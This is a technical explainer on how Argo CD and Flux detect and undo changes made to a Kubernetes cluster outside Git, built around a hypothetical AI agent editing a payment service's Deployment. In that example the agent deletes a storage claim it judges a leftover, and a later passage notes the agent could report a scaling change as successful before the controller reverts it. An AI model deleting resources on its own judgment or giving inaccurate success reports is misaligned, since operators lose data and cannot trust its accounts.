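# GitOps reconciliation: how Argo CD and Flux reverse changes made outside Git

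## What GitOps is and what counts as an out-of-band change

GitOps is a way of running software in which a Git repository holds a system's intended configuration, and a program repeatedly compares the system with that configuration and corrects any differences. Git is the version-control tool most programmers use for their code. It records each change to a set of files as a commit, with the author, the date and the text before and after. People mostly practise GitOps on Kubernetes, an open-source platform that runs applications in containers (programs packaged with the files they need) across a group of machines called a cluster.

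The practice grew up around Flux, which began with a commit by Peter Bourgon on 7 July 2016 (Flux, 2026). The word GitOps came from a blog post by Weaveworks, the company developing Flux at the time. SE Radio's *Alexis Richardson on GitOps* (2020) traces the idea to Weaveworks' recovery after its entire infrastructure was wiped out. Argo CD began at the software company Intuit. Both Flux and Argo CD are open-source GitOps controllers, programs that fetch the configuration from Git, compare it with the cluster and act on any differences.

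An AI agent, an AI system that acts through tools such as a command line, can change a cluster much as an engineer can. Stefan Prodan, a core maintainer of Flux, writes in the anniversary post that the project's next decade is about agents that diagnose faults and propose fixes while users stay in control. An agent with write access can also edit the cluster directly, but GitOps programs are designed to remove such edits. How much of the agent's work they undo depends on details of Kubernetes that take only a few terms to explain.

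### Kubernetes objects and the loops that act on them

A Kubernetes cluster consists of a control plane, which manages it, and one or more worker machines called nodes. People and programs read and change the cluster through the control plane's API server, which stores its data in a database called etcd. An engineer using kubectl (the Kubernetes command-line tool), a deployment script and an AI agent all send their requests to the same API server. Live state means what the API server holds for the cluster's objects at a given moment.

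The Kubernetes documentation describes an object as a "record of intent": once it exists, the system works to keep the thing it describes in existence. Most objects have a spec, which holds the settings that somebody asked for, and a status, in which Kubernetes reports what it currently observes. People usually write objects down as manifests, text files that give the kind of object, its name and its spec. kubectl converts a manifest into a request to the API server. Here is a manifest for checkout, the payment service of an imaginary web shop:

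```yaml
apiVersion: apps/v1
kind: Deployment
metadata:
  name: checkout
spec:
  replicas: 3
  selector:
    matchLabels:
      app: checkout
  template:
    metadata:
      labels:
        app: checkout
    spec:
      containers:
      - name: checkout
        image: checkout:1.8.2
        resources:
          limits:
            memory: 512Mi
```

The part under `template` describes a Pod. Kubernetes' *Pods* defines a Pod as the smallest deployable unit, a group of one or more containers that share storage and a network address. In checkout, each Pod has one container, which runs version 1.8.2 of the program with a memory limit of 512 mebibytes. The operating system kills the program if it exceeds that limit. The Deployment keeps a set of these Pods running, in this case three.

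According to Kubernetes' *Deployments*, changing the number of replicas only adds or removes Pods. Changing the template, such as by using a new image or adding an environment variable (a named setting that a program reads when it starts), triggers a rollout, in which Kubernetes replaces every Pod with a new one. By default, it keeps at least 75% of the desired number of Pods up during the rollout.

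A controller does this work by watching the cluster, comparing what it finds with a target, requesting changes where the two differ, and starting again. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares it to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and turns equipment on or off until the room matches the setting. If one of checkout's three Pods fails, the built-in controllers find two Pods instead of the target three and request another from the API server. The kubelet, a program on one of the nodes, then starts the container.

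In the Kubernetes documentation, "desired state" means the spec of an object inside the cluster, while in GitOps it means the configuration declared in Git. The Deployment controller takes its target from the live spec, whoever wrote it. If somebody changes `replicas` from 3 to 6 in the cluster, Kubernetes starts three more Pods, even though the manifest in Git still has 3. Kubernetes on its own therefore carries out an agent's edit rather than resisting it. A GitOps controller takes its target from the manifest in Git and adjusts the object in the API server to match.

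### The four OpenGitOps principles

OpenGitOps, a standards project with Amazon, GitHub, Red Hat and Weaveworks among its founding members, sets out what a system needs in order to count as GitOps. More than 60 companies contributed to version 1.0 of its principles, and the text had 34 co-authors, according to OpenGitOps' *1.0 announcement*. There are four:

1. Declarative. The desired state describes the result and leaves out the steps that lead to it. A manifest contains "3 replicas", never "add one replica".
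2. Versioned and immutable. The store that holds the desired state must protect past versions from alteration and keep the complete history. In Git, a person who wants to undo a change adds a revert commit, a new commit that restores the earlier content, and the mistaken commit stays on record.
3. Pulled automatically. Programs fetch the declarations from the source themselves.
4. Continuously reconciled. Programs "continuously observe actual system state and attempt to apply the desired state".

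The project calls these programs "software agents", meaning controllers such as Argo CD and Flux, not AI agents. The fourth principle uses the word "attempt", which allows for failure, and gives no interval for "continuously", so a system that corrects a change within seconds and one that takes many minutes can both satisfy it.

A team can lack that fourth property for a long time without noticing. Arthur, in *Git as source of truth is a property, not a slogan*, retells the post-mortem of a team that released its configuration from Git through an automated pipeline. Somebody had fixed a database problem by running `kubectl edit` on a ConfigMap, an object that holds settings for Pods to read, and had not copied the fix into Git. Everything ran well for six months, until a routine release applied the old setting from Git and the new Pods could not connect to the database. Going back to the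 previous image did not help, because it started with the same wrong setting.

Arthur's account is second-hand and the team is anonymous, but the mechanism is ordinary. The team had the declarations and the history, but no program compared them with the cluster between releases, so a difference could persist until a release happened to overwrite it. The team installed Argo CD in response.

Both controllers need a mapping from parts of Git to parts of the cluster. In Argo CD, an object called an Application specifies the repository, the branch to follow, the folder of manifests, and the cluster and namespace (a named compartment within a cluster) to apply them to. Flux uses one object for the source and another, the Kustomization, for applying what the source contains. The tracked branch is the branch or other revision that the controller reads. Applications and Kustomizations are themselves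 objects in the API server, so anyone with sufficient permissions there, including an agent, can also edit the controller's instructions.

### Two routes into the cluster

An agent can change a cluster by writing to its API server, either with kubectl or through another tool. The API server checks whether the agent has permission and whether the request is valid, but not whether the change matches Git. The change takes effect in the live state immediately. The API server records which writer set which field, under a name known as the field manager, but nothing records the reason for the change unless the agent writes it down. According to the Kubernetes documentation, commands that act on live objects provide no history of previous configurations, bypass change review, and leave no audit trail associated with the change.

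The agent can also edit the manifest and commit the edit to the repository. The edit doesn't affect the cluster until the commit reaches the tracked branch and the controller fetches it. Governor (2017), in *Oh Hai GitOps. What is GitOps?*, reported that Weaveworks used "GitOps" to mean operations by pull request. A pull request is a proposal to merge a commit, which colleagues can inspect first, so someone may review the agent's change before it goes live. The agent also needs no credentials for the cluster. Arthur's team removed the cluster credentials from its release pipeline and left it with an account that could write to one repository. Argo CD, running inside the cluster, applied the changes.

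A GitOps controller applies changes committed to Git and can reverse changes made directly in the cluster. Flux's *Selective drift correction with ignore rules* lists the reversal of manual kubectl edits among the guarantees of continuous reconciliation. In Argo CD, the reversal depends on a setting called self-heal, and Arthur's team at first ran the program in a mode that only listed differences. A commit on the tracked branch becomes the new desired state even if it contains a mistake. If an agent commits a bad memory limit and an engineer corrects it by hand in the cluster, the controller removes the engineer's correction.

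An out-of-band change is any change made directly to the cluster instead of through the Git repository, regardless of who or what makes it and why. Examples include an engineer's emergency repair and, in an example from Flux, an autoscaler (a controller that adjusts the number of replicas to the load) raising a replica count from 2 to 5. The Pods that Kubernetes creates for a Deployment don't count, even though they aren't in Git, because they follow from an object that is.

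Drift is a difference between desired and live state that the controller detects when it compares them. It can occur without an out-of-band change, since a new commit creates a difference that lasts until the controller applies it. Conversely, the controller does not report an out-of-band change to anything its comparison leaves out.

### The checkout example

Suppose the web shop's repository has a folder for the payment service, and a GitOps controller reconciles the cluster with that folder. The folder holds two manifests. One is the Deployment printed above, with 3 replicas, a fixed image and a memory limit. The other declares a PersistentVolumeClaim named checkout-reports. Kubernetes' *Persistent Volumes* defines such a claim as a user's request for storage; the storage itself is a separate object, a PersistentVolume. A nightly job writes order reports to this storage, and during the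 day no Pod that uses the claim exists.

One afternoon customers complain that checkout responds slowly. The team asks an agent to investigate and gives it kubectl with permission to write. The agent commits nothing to Git. It does four things in the cluster:

- (a) It scales the Deployment from 3 replicas to 6. Git declares this field, with another value.
- (b) It adds an environment variable, `LOG_LEVEL=debug`, to the Pod template in order to get more detailed logs. Git declares the Deployment but does not mention the variable.
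- (c) It creates a ConfigMap, checkout-tuning, to hold some connection settings that it means to try out. Git contains no such object.
- (d) It deletes the claim checkout-reports, which looks like a leftover because no Pod is using it. Git declares the claim, and the live state no longer contains it.

The API server accepts all four requests. Three more Pods start for (a). For (b), Kubernetes replaces the Pods in steps until every one has the variable. The ConfigMap from (c) now exists in the cluster, but no Pod refers to it yet. Kubernetes deletes the claim in (d) right away because no Pod is using it; otherwise it would postpone the deletion. Both manifests on the tracked branch are unchanged since that morning.

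## How Argo CD and Flux detect drift

A live object always contains more than its manifest. The manifest for checkout has 20 lines, but the live Deployment also has a unique ID, timestamps, a status and default values for settings that the manifest leaves out, such as a grace period of 30 seconds when a Pod shuts down. A line-by-line comparison would therefore show differences even if nobody had changed the object. Argo CD and Flux instead predict what the object would look like if they applied the manifest again, and compare that prediction with the live object. If the two differ, the object has drifted. The controllers calculate the prediction differently, so they get different results for one of the agent's changes to checkout.

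### From a commit to finished manifests

Argo CD reads Git through a component called the repo server. According to Argo CD's *High Availability*, the repo server keeps a clone of the repository, looks up the commit the tracked branch points to, and produces the manifests for each application. If the folder holds plain YAML files, as checkout's does, the repo server only has to read them. Other teams use Kustomize, which applies small changes to a base set of manifests (a lower replica count for a test cluster, for example), or Helm, which fills in manifest templates from a file of values. The repo server runs these tools, and Argo CD uses only their output in the comparison.

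Rendering is usually the slowest part of the cycle, so the repo server caches the result for each commit, by default for 24 hours. However, manifests can change without a new commit if a Kustomize folder refers to a base in another repository, or if someone changes a Helm chart without raising its version number. Argo CD can then keep comparing the cluster with outdated manifests until the cache expires.

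In Flux, the source object is a GitRepository. Flux keeps a copy of its content inside the cluster, and each Kustomization points to a folder in that copy. According to Flux's *Kustomization*, the Kustomization controller builds the manifests with Kustomize and generates the Kustomize file itself if the folder has only plain YAML. It can also fill in variables, including from ConfigMaps and Secrets in the cluster. When variables come from the cluster, the desired state depends partly on live objects. If an agent edited one of these ConfigMaps, Flux would render and apply different manifests without a new commit. A team can guard against this only by declaring the ConfigMap in Git as well.

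Flux handles Helm charts with a separate controller. That controller's drift detection, which is off by default, compares live objects with the release record that Helm stores in the cluster. The following description of Flux covers Kustomizations, which would handle checkout's folder of plain YAML.

If Argo CD or Flux cannot render a folder after a commit, it also stops detecting drift for that folder, because it has nothing to compare with the cluster. Argo CD shows the application's status as Unknown. Flux marks the Kustomization as not ready, with a reason such as BuildFailed, and keeps retrying.

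### Matching manifests with live objects

For each manifest, the controller looks for a live object with the same kind, namespace and name. If it finds none, the whole object counts as drift. This is how both controllers detect that the agent deleted the claim checkout-reports in action (d).

The reverse case is harder. A cluster contains many objects that never came from Git, so when a live object has no manifest, the controller needs to know whether it applied that object in the past. Argo CD answers this with a mark on the object. Since version 3.0 the default mark is an annotation, a note in the object's metadata. If the web shop's Application has the name checkout and the namespace is shop, the Deployment carries this one:

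```yaml
metadata:
  annotations:
    argocd.argoproj.io/tracking-id: checkout:apps/Deployment:shop/checkout
```

The annotation's value lists the Application, then the object's own kind, namespace and name. Earlier versions of Argo CD used a label by default, which other tools also write. The annotation is more reliable because it identifies the object it belongs to. If someone copies the Deployment's metadata into a new object, the annotation doesn't match that object and Argo CD ignores it. If an object with a matching annotation is no longer in Git but still in the cluster, Argo CD marks the application "OutOfSync", its status for drift. Argo CD's *Diffing Customization* lists this as one reason an application can stay OutOfSync right after a successful sync, if the team has turned pruning off.

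Flux keeps a list instead. After each successful apply, it records the objects in the Kustomization's status as an inventory. For checkout, the inventory would look like this:

```yaml
inventory:
  entries:
  - id: shop_checkout_apps_Deployment
    v: v1
  - id: shop_checkout-reports__PersistentVolumeClaim
    v: v1
```

Each entry joins the namespace, name, API group and kind with underscores. The claim's entry has two underscores in a row because the claim belongs to the core group, whose name is empty. If an object is in the inventory but not in the newly rendered manifests, Flux treats it as one that it applied earlier and that has since been removed from Git.

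The ConfigMap checkout-tuning, which the agent created in action (c), has no manifest, tracking annotation or inventory entry, so neither controller compares it with anything. Argo CD can list such objects as orphaned and show a warning if a team enables that feature, but this doesn't affect the sync status.

The controllers also read live state differently. Argo CD keeps a copy of the cluster's objects in memory and updates it through watches, connections over which the API server sends each change as it happens. By default, the application controller processes these changes in batches every 100 milliseconds, so the agent's edits reach the copy almost at once. Flux reads the live objects from the API server at the interval set in the Kustomization.

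### Argo CD's three-way comparison

Argo CD's *Diff Strategies* describes three methods of comparison. The default compares three versions of each object: the manifest in Git, the live object, and the last-applied manifest. The third comes from the `kubectl.kubernetes.io/last-applied-configuration` annotation, which contains a full copy of the manifest. `kubectl apply` writes this annotation, and so does Argo CD, because it applies objects through kubectl's library.

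Argo CD's comparison code builds the predicted object in steps:

1. It compares the last applied manifest with the one in Git. If a field appears only in the last applied manifest, someone has removed it from Git, and the code marks it for deletion.
2. It compares Git with the live object. If a field in Git is missing from the live object or has another value there, the code marks it to take Git's value.
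3. It makes both sets of changes to a copy of the live object and fills in Kubernetes' default values.
4. It compares the result with the live object, byte for byte.

The outcome for any single field depends on where the field appears:

- If Git declares the field, a different live value is drift.
- If Git doesn't declare it but the last applied manifest does, its continued presence in the live object is drift, unless the live value happens to equal the default.
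- If neither declares it, the prediction simply copies the live value, and the field can never count as drift.

Action (a) falls under the first rule, since Git has 3 replicas and the live object has 6. The second rule would apply if a commit deleted the `replicas` line from checkout's manifest. The code would remove the value from its prediction, fill in the Kubernetes default of 1, and find drift because the live value is 3. `LOG_LEVEL`, from action (b), falls under the third rule. Argo CD doesn't report it, and if the agent had made no other change, the application would still appear as "Synced".

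If the annotation is missing, the code uses the manifest from Git instead. The first step then compares the manifest with itself and finds no difference, so Argo CD cannot detect that a field has been removed from Git.

kubectl and Argo CD share the annotation, which records the content of the last apply but not who wrote it. If the agent had written a full manifest that included `LOG_LEVEL` and run `kubectl apply`, the annotation would contain the variable and Git would not, so Argo CD would report it as drift. The same variable with the same value can therefore count as drift or not, depending on which kubectl command set it.

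The three-way method detects a manual edit to `replicas` or the memory limit because Git declares both fields. 01Cloud's engineering blog lists changes made with `kubectl patch` or `kubectl edit` among the method's pitfalls, but that warning is fair only for fields that Git doesn't declare.

### Field ownership in server-side apply

Kubernetes has a newer way to apply a manifest, server-side apply, in which the API server does the merging. It relies on the record of field managers, which the API server keeps in the object's metadata under `managedFields`. If Flux manages checkout and the agent used kubectl's `scale` and `set env` commands, the record looks roughly like this after actions (a) and (b), leaving out times, API versions and a few of Flux's fields:

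```yaml
managedFields:
- manager: kustomize-controller
  operation: Apply
  fieldsV1:
    f:spec:
      f:template:
        f:spec:
          f:containers:
            k:{"name":"checkout"}:
              f:image: {}
              f:resources:
                f:limits:
                  f:memory: {}
- manager: kubectl
  operation: Update
  subresource: scale
  fieldsV1:
    f:spec:
      f:replicas: {}
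- manager: kubectl-set
  operation: Update
  fieldsV1:
    f:spec:
      f:template:
        f:spec:
          f:containers:
            k:{"name":"checkout"}:
              f:env:
                k:{"name":"LOG_LEVEL"}:
                  f:value: {}
```

Each entry begins with a field manager and lists the fields it owns. The prefix `f:` marks a field, and `k:` marks a list item, which Kubernetes identifies by a key such as its name. The first entry belongs to the Flux component that handles Kustomizations. `Apply` means that the manager used server-side apply, and `Update` means that it changed the object in some other way. The extract doesn't include the fields' values.

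A writer that applies a manifest owns every field in it. If the writer's next manifest omits one of those fields, the API server deletes the field from the object, unless another writer also owns it. If a manifest would change a field that another writer owns, the API server rejects it and reports a conflict, but the writer can force the change and take ownership of the field, as GitOps controllers normally do. An ordinary edit that changes a value takes ownership without a conflict. The `replicas` field is missing from Flux's entry because the agent's command changed its value and so took ownership of it.

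With server-side apply alone, Flux would reset `replicas` to 3 the next time it applied its manifest, but it would leave `LOG_LEVEL` unchanged because another writer owns that variable. Server-side apply is designed this way so that several programs can share an object. For example, an autoscaler can own the replica count while a deployment tool owns the image.

The older annotation-based method is still common. Kubernetes' *KEP-3805* proposes making server-side apply the default for `kubectl apply`, partly to simplify kubectl, but its first phase keeps the older method as the default.

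### Server-side diff in Argo CD

In server-side apply's dry-run mode, the API server merges the manifest, fills in defaults, runs its usual checks and returns the resulting object without storing it. That result can serve directly as the predicted object. Argo CD's server-side diff uses this mode, sending a dry run for each object that exists both in Git and in the cluster. It skips objects that exist in only one of the two, because no dry run is needed to tell that they are missing or surplus.

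The method became stable in version 3.1, but teams have to turn it on. Argo CD's *argocd-application-controller Command Reference* for version 3.5 still lists its default as "false". No later major version has replaced the 3.x line, and CNCF's *ArgoCon North America 2026*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a community still anticipating Argo CD 4.0.

Dry runs make extra requests to the API server, so Argo CD caches the result and repeats the dry run only after certain events, such as a new commit, a requested refresh, or a change to the Application or the live object. But dry runs also include the team's own admission checks, which are programs that the API server consults before it stores an object. These checks can therefore reject a manifest during the comparison, before anyone tries to sync.

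Some admission programs alter objects instead of rejecting them, for example by adding a security setting to every Pod. By default, Argo CD leaves these alterations out of the result. It keeps the predicted values for fields that belong to its own field manager in the dry run and takes every other field from the live object. This step is meant for admission programs, but it applies to every field that Argo CD doesn't own, so `LOG_LEVEL` is again not drift.

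Server-side diff works best when Argo CD also syncs with server-side apply. 01Cloud warns that combining server-side diff with the older client-side apply can hide removals. Client-side apply leaves Argo CD's fields under `Update` in the ownership record, but a dry run removes only fields that the writer previously set under `Apply`. If a commit deletes a field from Git, the dry run can therefore leave it in place, and the comparison shows no difference.

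Argo CD's third method, structured-merge diff, runs automatically when a team syncs with server-side apply but hasn't turned on server-side diff. It runs the same merging code as the API server inside Argo CD. Structured-merge diff caused problems with custom resource types that define their own default values, so the project is phasing it out in favour of server-side diff.

### Flux's dry run

At each interval, the Flux controller normally sends every rendered manifest to the API server as a server-side apply dry run, compares the returned object with the live one, and corrects any drift in the same pass. In an example from the Flux documentation, a pass that created three objects took 176 milliseconds.

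Flux deletes `LOG_LEVEL`, although the ownership rules alone would lead it to treat the field as Argo CD does. According to its documentation, Flux's default policy, Override, reverts all changes made with kubectl to the objects it manages. Before applying the manifest, Flux takes over the fields from manual kubectl edits. `LOG_LEVEL` then counts as one of Flux's own fields, and since the manifest doesn't contain it, the API server deletes it.

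A team can choose another policy for an object by adding an annotation to its manifest in Git. Under the Merge policy, Flux keeps fields that other tools have added if Git doesn't declare them. Flux would therefore leave `LOG_LEVEL` in place but still reset `replicas`.

Some lists can't be shared this way. Kubernetes tracks the owner of each of a container's environment variables separately, but it treats a Pod's tolerations (settings that allow it to run on certain restricted nodes) as a single value. If Git declares one toleration and somebody adds a second, the whole list differs from Git, so Flux reverts it even under Merge.

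Flux has no equivalent of Argo CD's OutOfSync, a state in which drift is known but still uncorrected. When Flux corrects an object, it emits a Kubernetes event naming the object, but these events expire. The Kustomization's status lasts longer and keeps a history of the last five reconciliations, but Flux combines reconciliations into one entry if they applied identical manifests with the same outcome. A pass that undoes the agent's edits applies the same manifests as the pass before it, so the history shows only a higher count and a later time.

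### The agent's changes under each method

This table gives the results for the agent's first three actions, assuming that it used kubectl's `scale` and `set env` commands for (a) and (b), that no ignore rule applies, and that each controller applied checkout's manifests beforehand:

| Action | Argo CD, three-way comparison (default) | Argo CD, server-side diff | Flux, default policy |
|---|---|---|---|
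| (a) `replicas` from 3 to 6; Git declares 3 | Drift | Drift | Drift |
| (b) adds `LOG_LEVEL`; Git doesn't mention it | Not drift | Not drift | Drift; Flux reverts kubectl edits |
| (c) creates the ConfigMap checkout-tuning | Not drift; no tracking mark | Not drift; no tracking mark | Not drift; not in the inventory |

Only the change to a declared field counts as drift under all three. Whether a change to an undeclared field counts depends on who the cluster records as the field's owner and how the controller treats that owner. An agent that checks its work by looking at Argo CD's status could see "Synced" while its variable is still in the Deployment, so that status is weaker evidence than it seems that nobody has changed the live object.

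### False drift

A controller can also report drift when nobody has changed anything that matters. Default values are the most obvious risk because every live object has many that its manifest lacks. The three-way method avoids most of them by ignoring undeclared fields, and it uses Kubernetes' own functions to fill in the remaining defaults. In a dry run, the API server fills in the defaults.

Other cases get through. Argo CD's documentation describes several in which an application can be OutOfSync immediately after a sync:

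- Some Helm charts generate a random value, such as a password, every time Helm renders the template. Two renderings of the same commit then differ. Because Argo CD caches what it renders, the difference may appear only when the cache expires or a new commit arrives, long after the sync that seemed to succeed.
- The built-in autoscaler, HorizontalPodAutoscaler, rearranges the list of metrics in its own object. The list has the same items as in Git but in a different order. The documented workaround is to put them in Git in the order that the autoscaler prefers.
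- A manifest may contain a field that Kubernetes doesn't recognise, perhaps because of a typing error. The API server drops it, so the field is always in Git and never in the live object.
- Custom kinds of objects can store a quantity in another notation. A manifest that requests `100m` of CPU, a tenth of a core, may come back as `0.1`.
- An admission program or another controller may change a declared field after each sync.

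Status fields were once another cause, because people sometimes copy a live object into Git along with its status. Since version 3.0, Argo CD has ignored status fields for all kinds of objects by default.

How often these cases occur depends on the software in the cluster, and vendors sometimes specify a method. PowerDNS's *Argo CD*, an installation guide for its Cloud Control product, requires server-side apply and server-side diff so that Argo CD does not falsely detect drift and can handle changes the cluster makes to the product's objects.

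False drift also makes real drift harder to see. If the payment service were permanently OutOfSync because of a reordered list, the agent's change from 3 replicas to 6 would not alter the application's status. An engineer would have to open the comparison and read the fields to find the change.

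## How and when drift is corrected

By default, Argo CD reports drift and leaves it in place. Someone has to start each sync of a new Application by hand, unless the team changes two settings that are easy to confuse. With automated sync, Argo CD starts a sync itself when the application is OutOfSync. Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy* presents it mainly as a way to deploy new commits. Changes to the live cluster still don't trigger a sync. Self-heal adds that trigger. A team sets both in the Application:

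```yaml
spec:
  syncPolicy:
    automated:
      enabled: true
      selfHeal: true
```

If `enabled` is false, Argo CD skips automated sync even when `selfHeal` is true. If `enabled` is missing, automated sync is on. Whether Argo CD reverses an agent's edits therefore depends on both fields.

Without self-heal, Argo CD's automated sync makes only one attempt for each combination of commit and application parameters. According to a comment in the controller's code, which Red Hat reproduces in a bug report, Argo CD would otherwise endlessly sync any application that stays OutOfSync after a successful sync.

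In the checkout example, Argo CD has already synced that morning's commit. When the agent scales the Deployment to 6 replicas and deletes the claim checkout-reports, Argo CD marks the application OutOfSync. Because self-heal is off, it leaves the Deployment at 6 replicas and does not recreate the claim.

### Live edits that disappear with self-heal off

Turning self-heal off doesn't protect a live edit, because the next sync overwrites it, whatever triggers that sync. Suppose an engineer releases version 1.8.3 of checkout an hour after the agent's change. The commit changes only the image, but the sync applies the whole manifest, including `replicas: 3`. Checkout loses half its Pods as the new version rolls out, and if it slows down again, the engineer will probably suspect the new version first.

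If the application is already OutOfSync because of the agent's edit, a new commit anywhere on the tracked branch can allow another sync attempt, even if the commit doesn't concern checkout.

Argo CD can also reverse live changes when an Application combines manifests from more than one repository, such as a Helm chart from one and a values file from another. Its documentation warns that a change in one source can trigger an automated sync even if the other sources have not changed, and recommends considering turning off automated sync if live changes have to last. If checkout's Application also used a repository maintained by the monitoring team, a commit by that team could reset the replica count.

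For a time, a bug made Argo CD revert manual changes without a new commit, even when self-heal was off. Red Hat's issue GITOPS-6150, *Argo CD reverts the manual changes made to the resource on cluster*, describes a customer who had turned on automated sync and pruning but not self-heal. Engineers raised replica counts and resource limits by hand to test them before committing them to Git, and Argo CD reverted each change.

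The customer's repositories were on Azure DevOps, but a Red Hat engineer reproduced the problem on GitHub. The cause was the kind of Git tag that the Application followed. A lightweight tag is just a name for a commit, while an annotated tag is a separate Git object with its own description and hash. Argo CD apparently confused the tag's hash with the commit's. This would explain the symptom, because a controller that compares the hash of its last sync with the wrong one finds a "new" revision every time. Azure DevOps requires a description for tags made in its web interface, so all of the customer's tags were annotated, while Bitbucket's interface creates lightweight ones.

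Red Hat has fixed the bug, which affected releases 1.14 and 1.15 of its OpenShift GitOps product. A team still running either release can't rely on the self-heal setting to predict what happens to an edit.

### The timing of self-heal

Argo CD checks Git for new commits every 120 seconds plus a random delay of up to 60 seconds, so it can take about three minutes to detect a commit. This interval doesn't affect live edits, which Argo CD detects almost at once. The only deliberate delay in correcting them is between self-heal attempts.

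The user guide gives that delay as 5 seconds, but Argo CD's command reference for version 3.5 lists a first delay of 2 seconds, which grows by a factor of 3 up to a cap of 300 seconds. The guide's figure appears to be left over from older releases. *argocd application controller*, the reference for version 2.3, lists a fixed default of 5 seconds, and the changelog for version 2.12.7 lists growing delays as a new feature. The command reference for the development version has the same three values as 3.5. According to *Release Process And Cadence*, minor releases come out around the start of February, May, August and November, so the defaults are unlikely to change before November 2026.

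The delay before attempt number *n* in a series is the smaller of 2 × 3ⁿ⁻¹ seconds and 300 seconds:

| Attempt in the series | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in seconds | 2 | 6 | 18 | 54 | 162 | 300 |

Without the cap, the sixth delay would be 486 seconds. With it, the first six delays add up to 542 seconds, or about nine minutes. The growing delay matters mainly when another writer keeps restoring its change. For a single edit made long after the last sync, the delay is at most the shortest one.

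The documentation doesn't say when the series starts again from 2 seconds. The controller's source code, as described on the Go package index pkg.go.dev, includes a setting named `selfHealBackoffCooldown`, and the name suggests that the series resets after a quiet period. Neither command reference lists an option for this setting or says how long that period is.

Other conditions can hold self-heal back for much longer than the delay:

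- If the last sync of the current commit failed, Argo CD doesn't start another for that commit, even with self-heal on. A team can configure retries. The example in the user guide allows five, with delays of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 seconds, so Argo CD would give up after a little over two and a half minutes. In Red Hat's bug report, the log repeated "Skipping auto-sync: failed previous sync attempt" indefinitely.
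- A rendering failure stops automated sync as well as drift detection.
- A sync has no time limit by default, and a new one for the same application has to wait until it ends. The controller also runs only ten such operations at once unless a team raises the number, so in a large installation a correction may have to queue.

The failed-sync rule matters most for an agent's edits. People often ask an agent to investigate when a commit fails to apply, and Argo CD won't reverse the agent's live changes until somebody pushes a commit or starts a sync by hand.

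### Correction at intervals in Flux

Flux corrects drift every time it reconciles a Kustomization, so it has no separate setting like Argo CD's self-heal. How long an edit lasts depends mainly on the interval in the Kustomization's spec. The example in Flux's documentation uses 10 minutes, and the recommended minimum is 60 seconds.

If an edit comes at a random moment, the average wait for the next pass is half the interval. At the documented 10-minute interval, that is 5 minutes, and the longest wait is 10 minutes, plus the time the pass takes. At the 60-second minimum, the average is 30 seconds, but Flux makes ten times as many passes. For a folder of 500 objects, the API server would handle about 500 dry runs a minute instead of about 50. Flux can also vary the interval randomly so that many Kustomizations don't run at the same moment, which changes these figures slightly.

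When the source has a new revision, Flux reconciles at once instead of waiting for the next interval, and it corrects drift at the same time. In a busy repository, a change made outside Git may therefore last only until the next commit.

Failures lengthen the wait for a correction. Flux retries after a failed pass, by default at the normal interval, so if the pass that would have corrected the drift fails, the wait can grow from 10 minutes to 20. Unlike Argo CD, Flux keeps trying the same commit. A Kustomization can also depend on others, and Flux doesn't apply it until they are ready. If checkout's Kustomization depended on one for the database, a database fault would also stop Flux from correcting drift in checkout.

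The interval affects whether an agent thinks its change succeeded. With a 10-minute interval and no new commits, an agent that scales checkout to 6 replicas and checks a minute later has a nine in ten chance of still finding 6. It could then report that the change succeeded, and Flux would reverse it within minutes. With Argo CD's self-heal, the same check would probably find 3 replicas.

### Drift modes for Helm releases

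For Helm charts, a team has to turn drift detection on in the HelmRelease, the Flux object that describes how to install a chart. Flux's *Helm Releases* describes two modes:

- In `warn` mode, Flux compares the release with the cluster at each interval and emits a Kubernetes event with a short summary of any drift. It changes nothing.
- In `enabled` mode, it also creates missing objects and patches changed ones, then emits a second event with the changes it made and any failures. If a correction fails, it continues to detect and correct until it succeeds or a new Helm action begins.

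The documented example uses an interval of 15 minutes, so the average wait is 7.5 minutes. It also ignores the `replicas` field of Deployments, a rule intended for teams that use an autoscaler. If someone copied that example for checkout, drift correction would be on but would leave the agent's 6 replicas in place.

In June 2025, the US Defense Department's Big Bang project, which deploys packages through Flux, decided to turn on drift correction for all its packages by default. Big Bang's *Enabling Flux Drift Detection* (2025) describes correction as part of defence in depth, the use of several layers of security so that one failure doesn't expose the system. It lists CPU, memory, replicas and images as settings that Flux would check against Git and reconcile.

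A package can override the default by turning detection off or excluding single fields, as in one example that excludes the size setting of the chat program Mattermost. Some newer packages were to start in `warn` mode until the project had tested them fully. According to estimates in the record, Flux's processor use may rise by 20–50% on average and its memory use by 10–25%, about 50 MiB, with more requests to the API server and possibly slower upgrades. The record gives no method for these estimates, so they are better read as a warning to plan for some overhead than as measurements. For a whole cluster, 50 MiB is small, about a tenth of the memory limit of one checkout Pod.

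### How long the six replicas last

When the agent scales checkout from 3 to 6 replicas, the change can last from seconds to months, depending on the set-up. The table assumes that syncs and passes succeed, that no ignore rule covers `replicas`, and that no new commit arrives unless a row mentions one.

| Set-up | Time until `replicas` is 3 again |
|---|---|
| Argo CD, manual sync | Until somebody syncs |
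| Argo CD, automated sync, self-heal off | Until the next sync, usually after a new commit, which Argo CD may take 3 minutes to detect |
| Argo CD, automated sync and self-heal | A few seconds |
| Flux Kustomization, 60-second interval | 30 seconds on average, 1 minute at most |
| Flux Kustomization, 10-minute interval | 5 minutes on average, 10 at most |
| Flux HelmRelease, `enabled`, 15-minute interval | 7.5 minutes on average, 15 at most |
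| Flux HelmRelease, `warn` or no detection | Until the next Helm upgrade |

The averages hold for an edit made at a random time, but the timing of an agent triggered by a new commit is not random. If the agent makes an edit just after Flux applies the commit, almost the whole interval remains, so the edit will last close to the maximum.

### What happens to the Pods

Resetting `replicas` from 6 to 3 stops three Pods, though not always the three that the agent added. Kubernetes first removes Pods not yet placed on a node. Among the rest, it starts with those on nodes that hold more of the Deployment's Pods, and then removes newer Pods before older ones. Any Pod it removes may be processing a customer's payment. The kubelet first signals each container to stop, so a program that finishes its open requests within the 30-second grace period loses no work.

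With self-heal, Argo CD may reverse the change before the extra Pods have started. Neither customers nor the agent would notice a difference, and the agent might conclude that more replicas don't help.

The environment variable `LOG_LEVEL=debug` affects the Pods more than the scaling does. Argo CD leaves the variable in place, so three Pods stop and the other three keep writing debug logs. Flux removes it, which triggers a rollout. If both edits are still live when the pass begins, three new Pods without the variable eventually replace all six. If a pass falls between the agent's two edits, checkout goes through two rollouts, one to add the variable and one to remove it.

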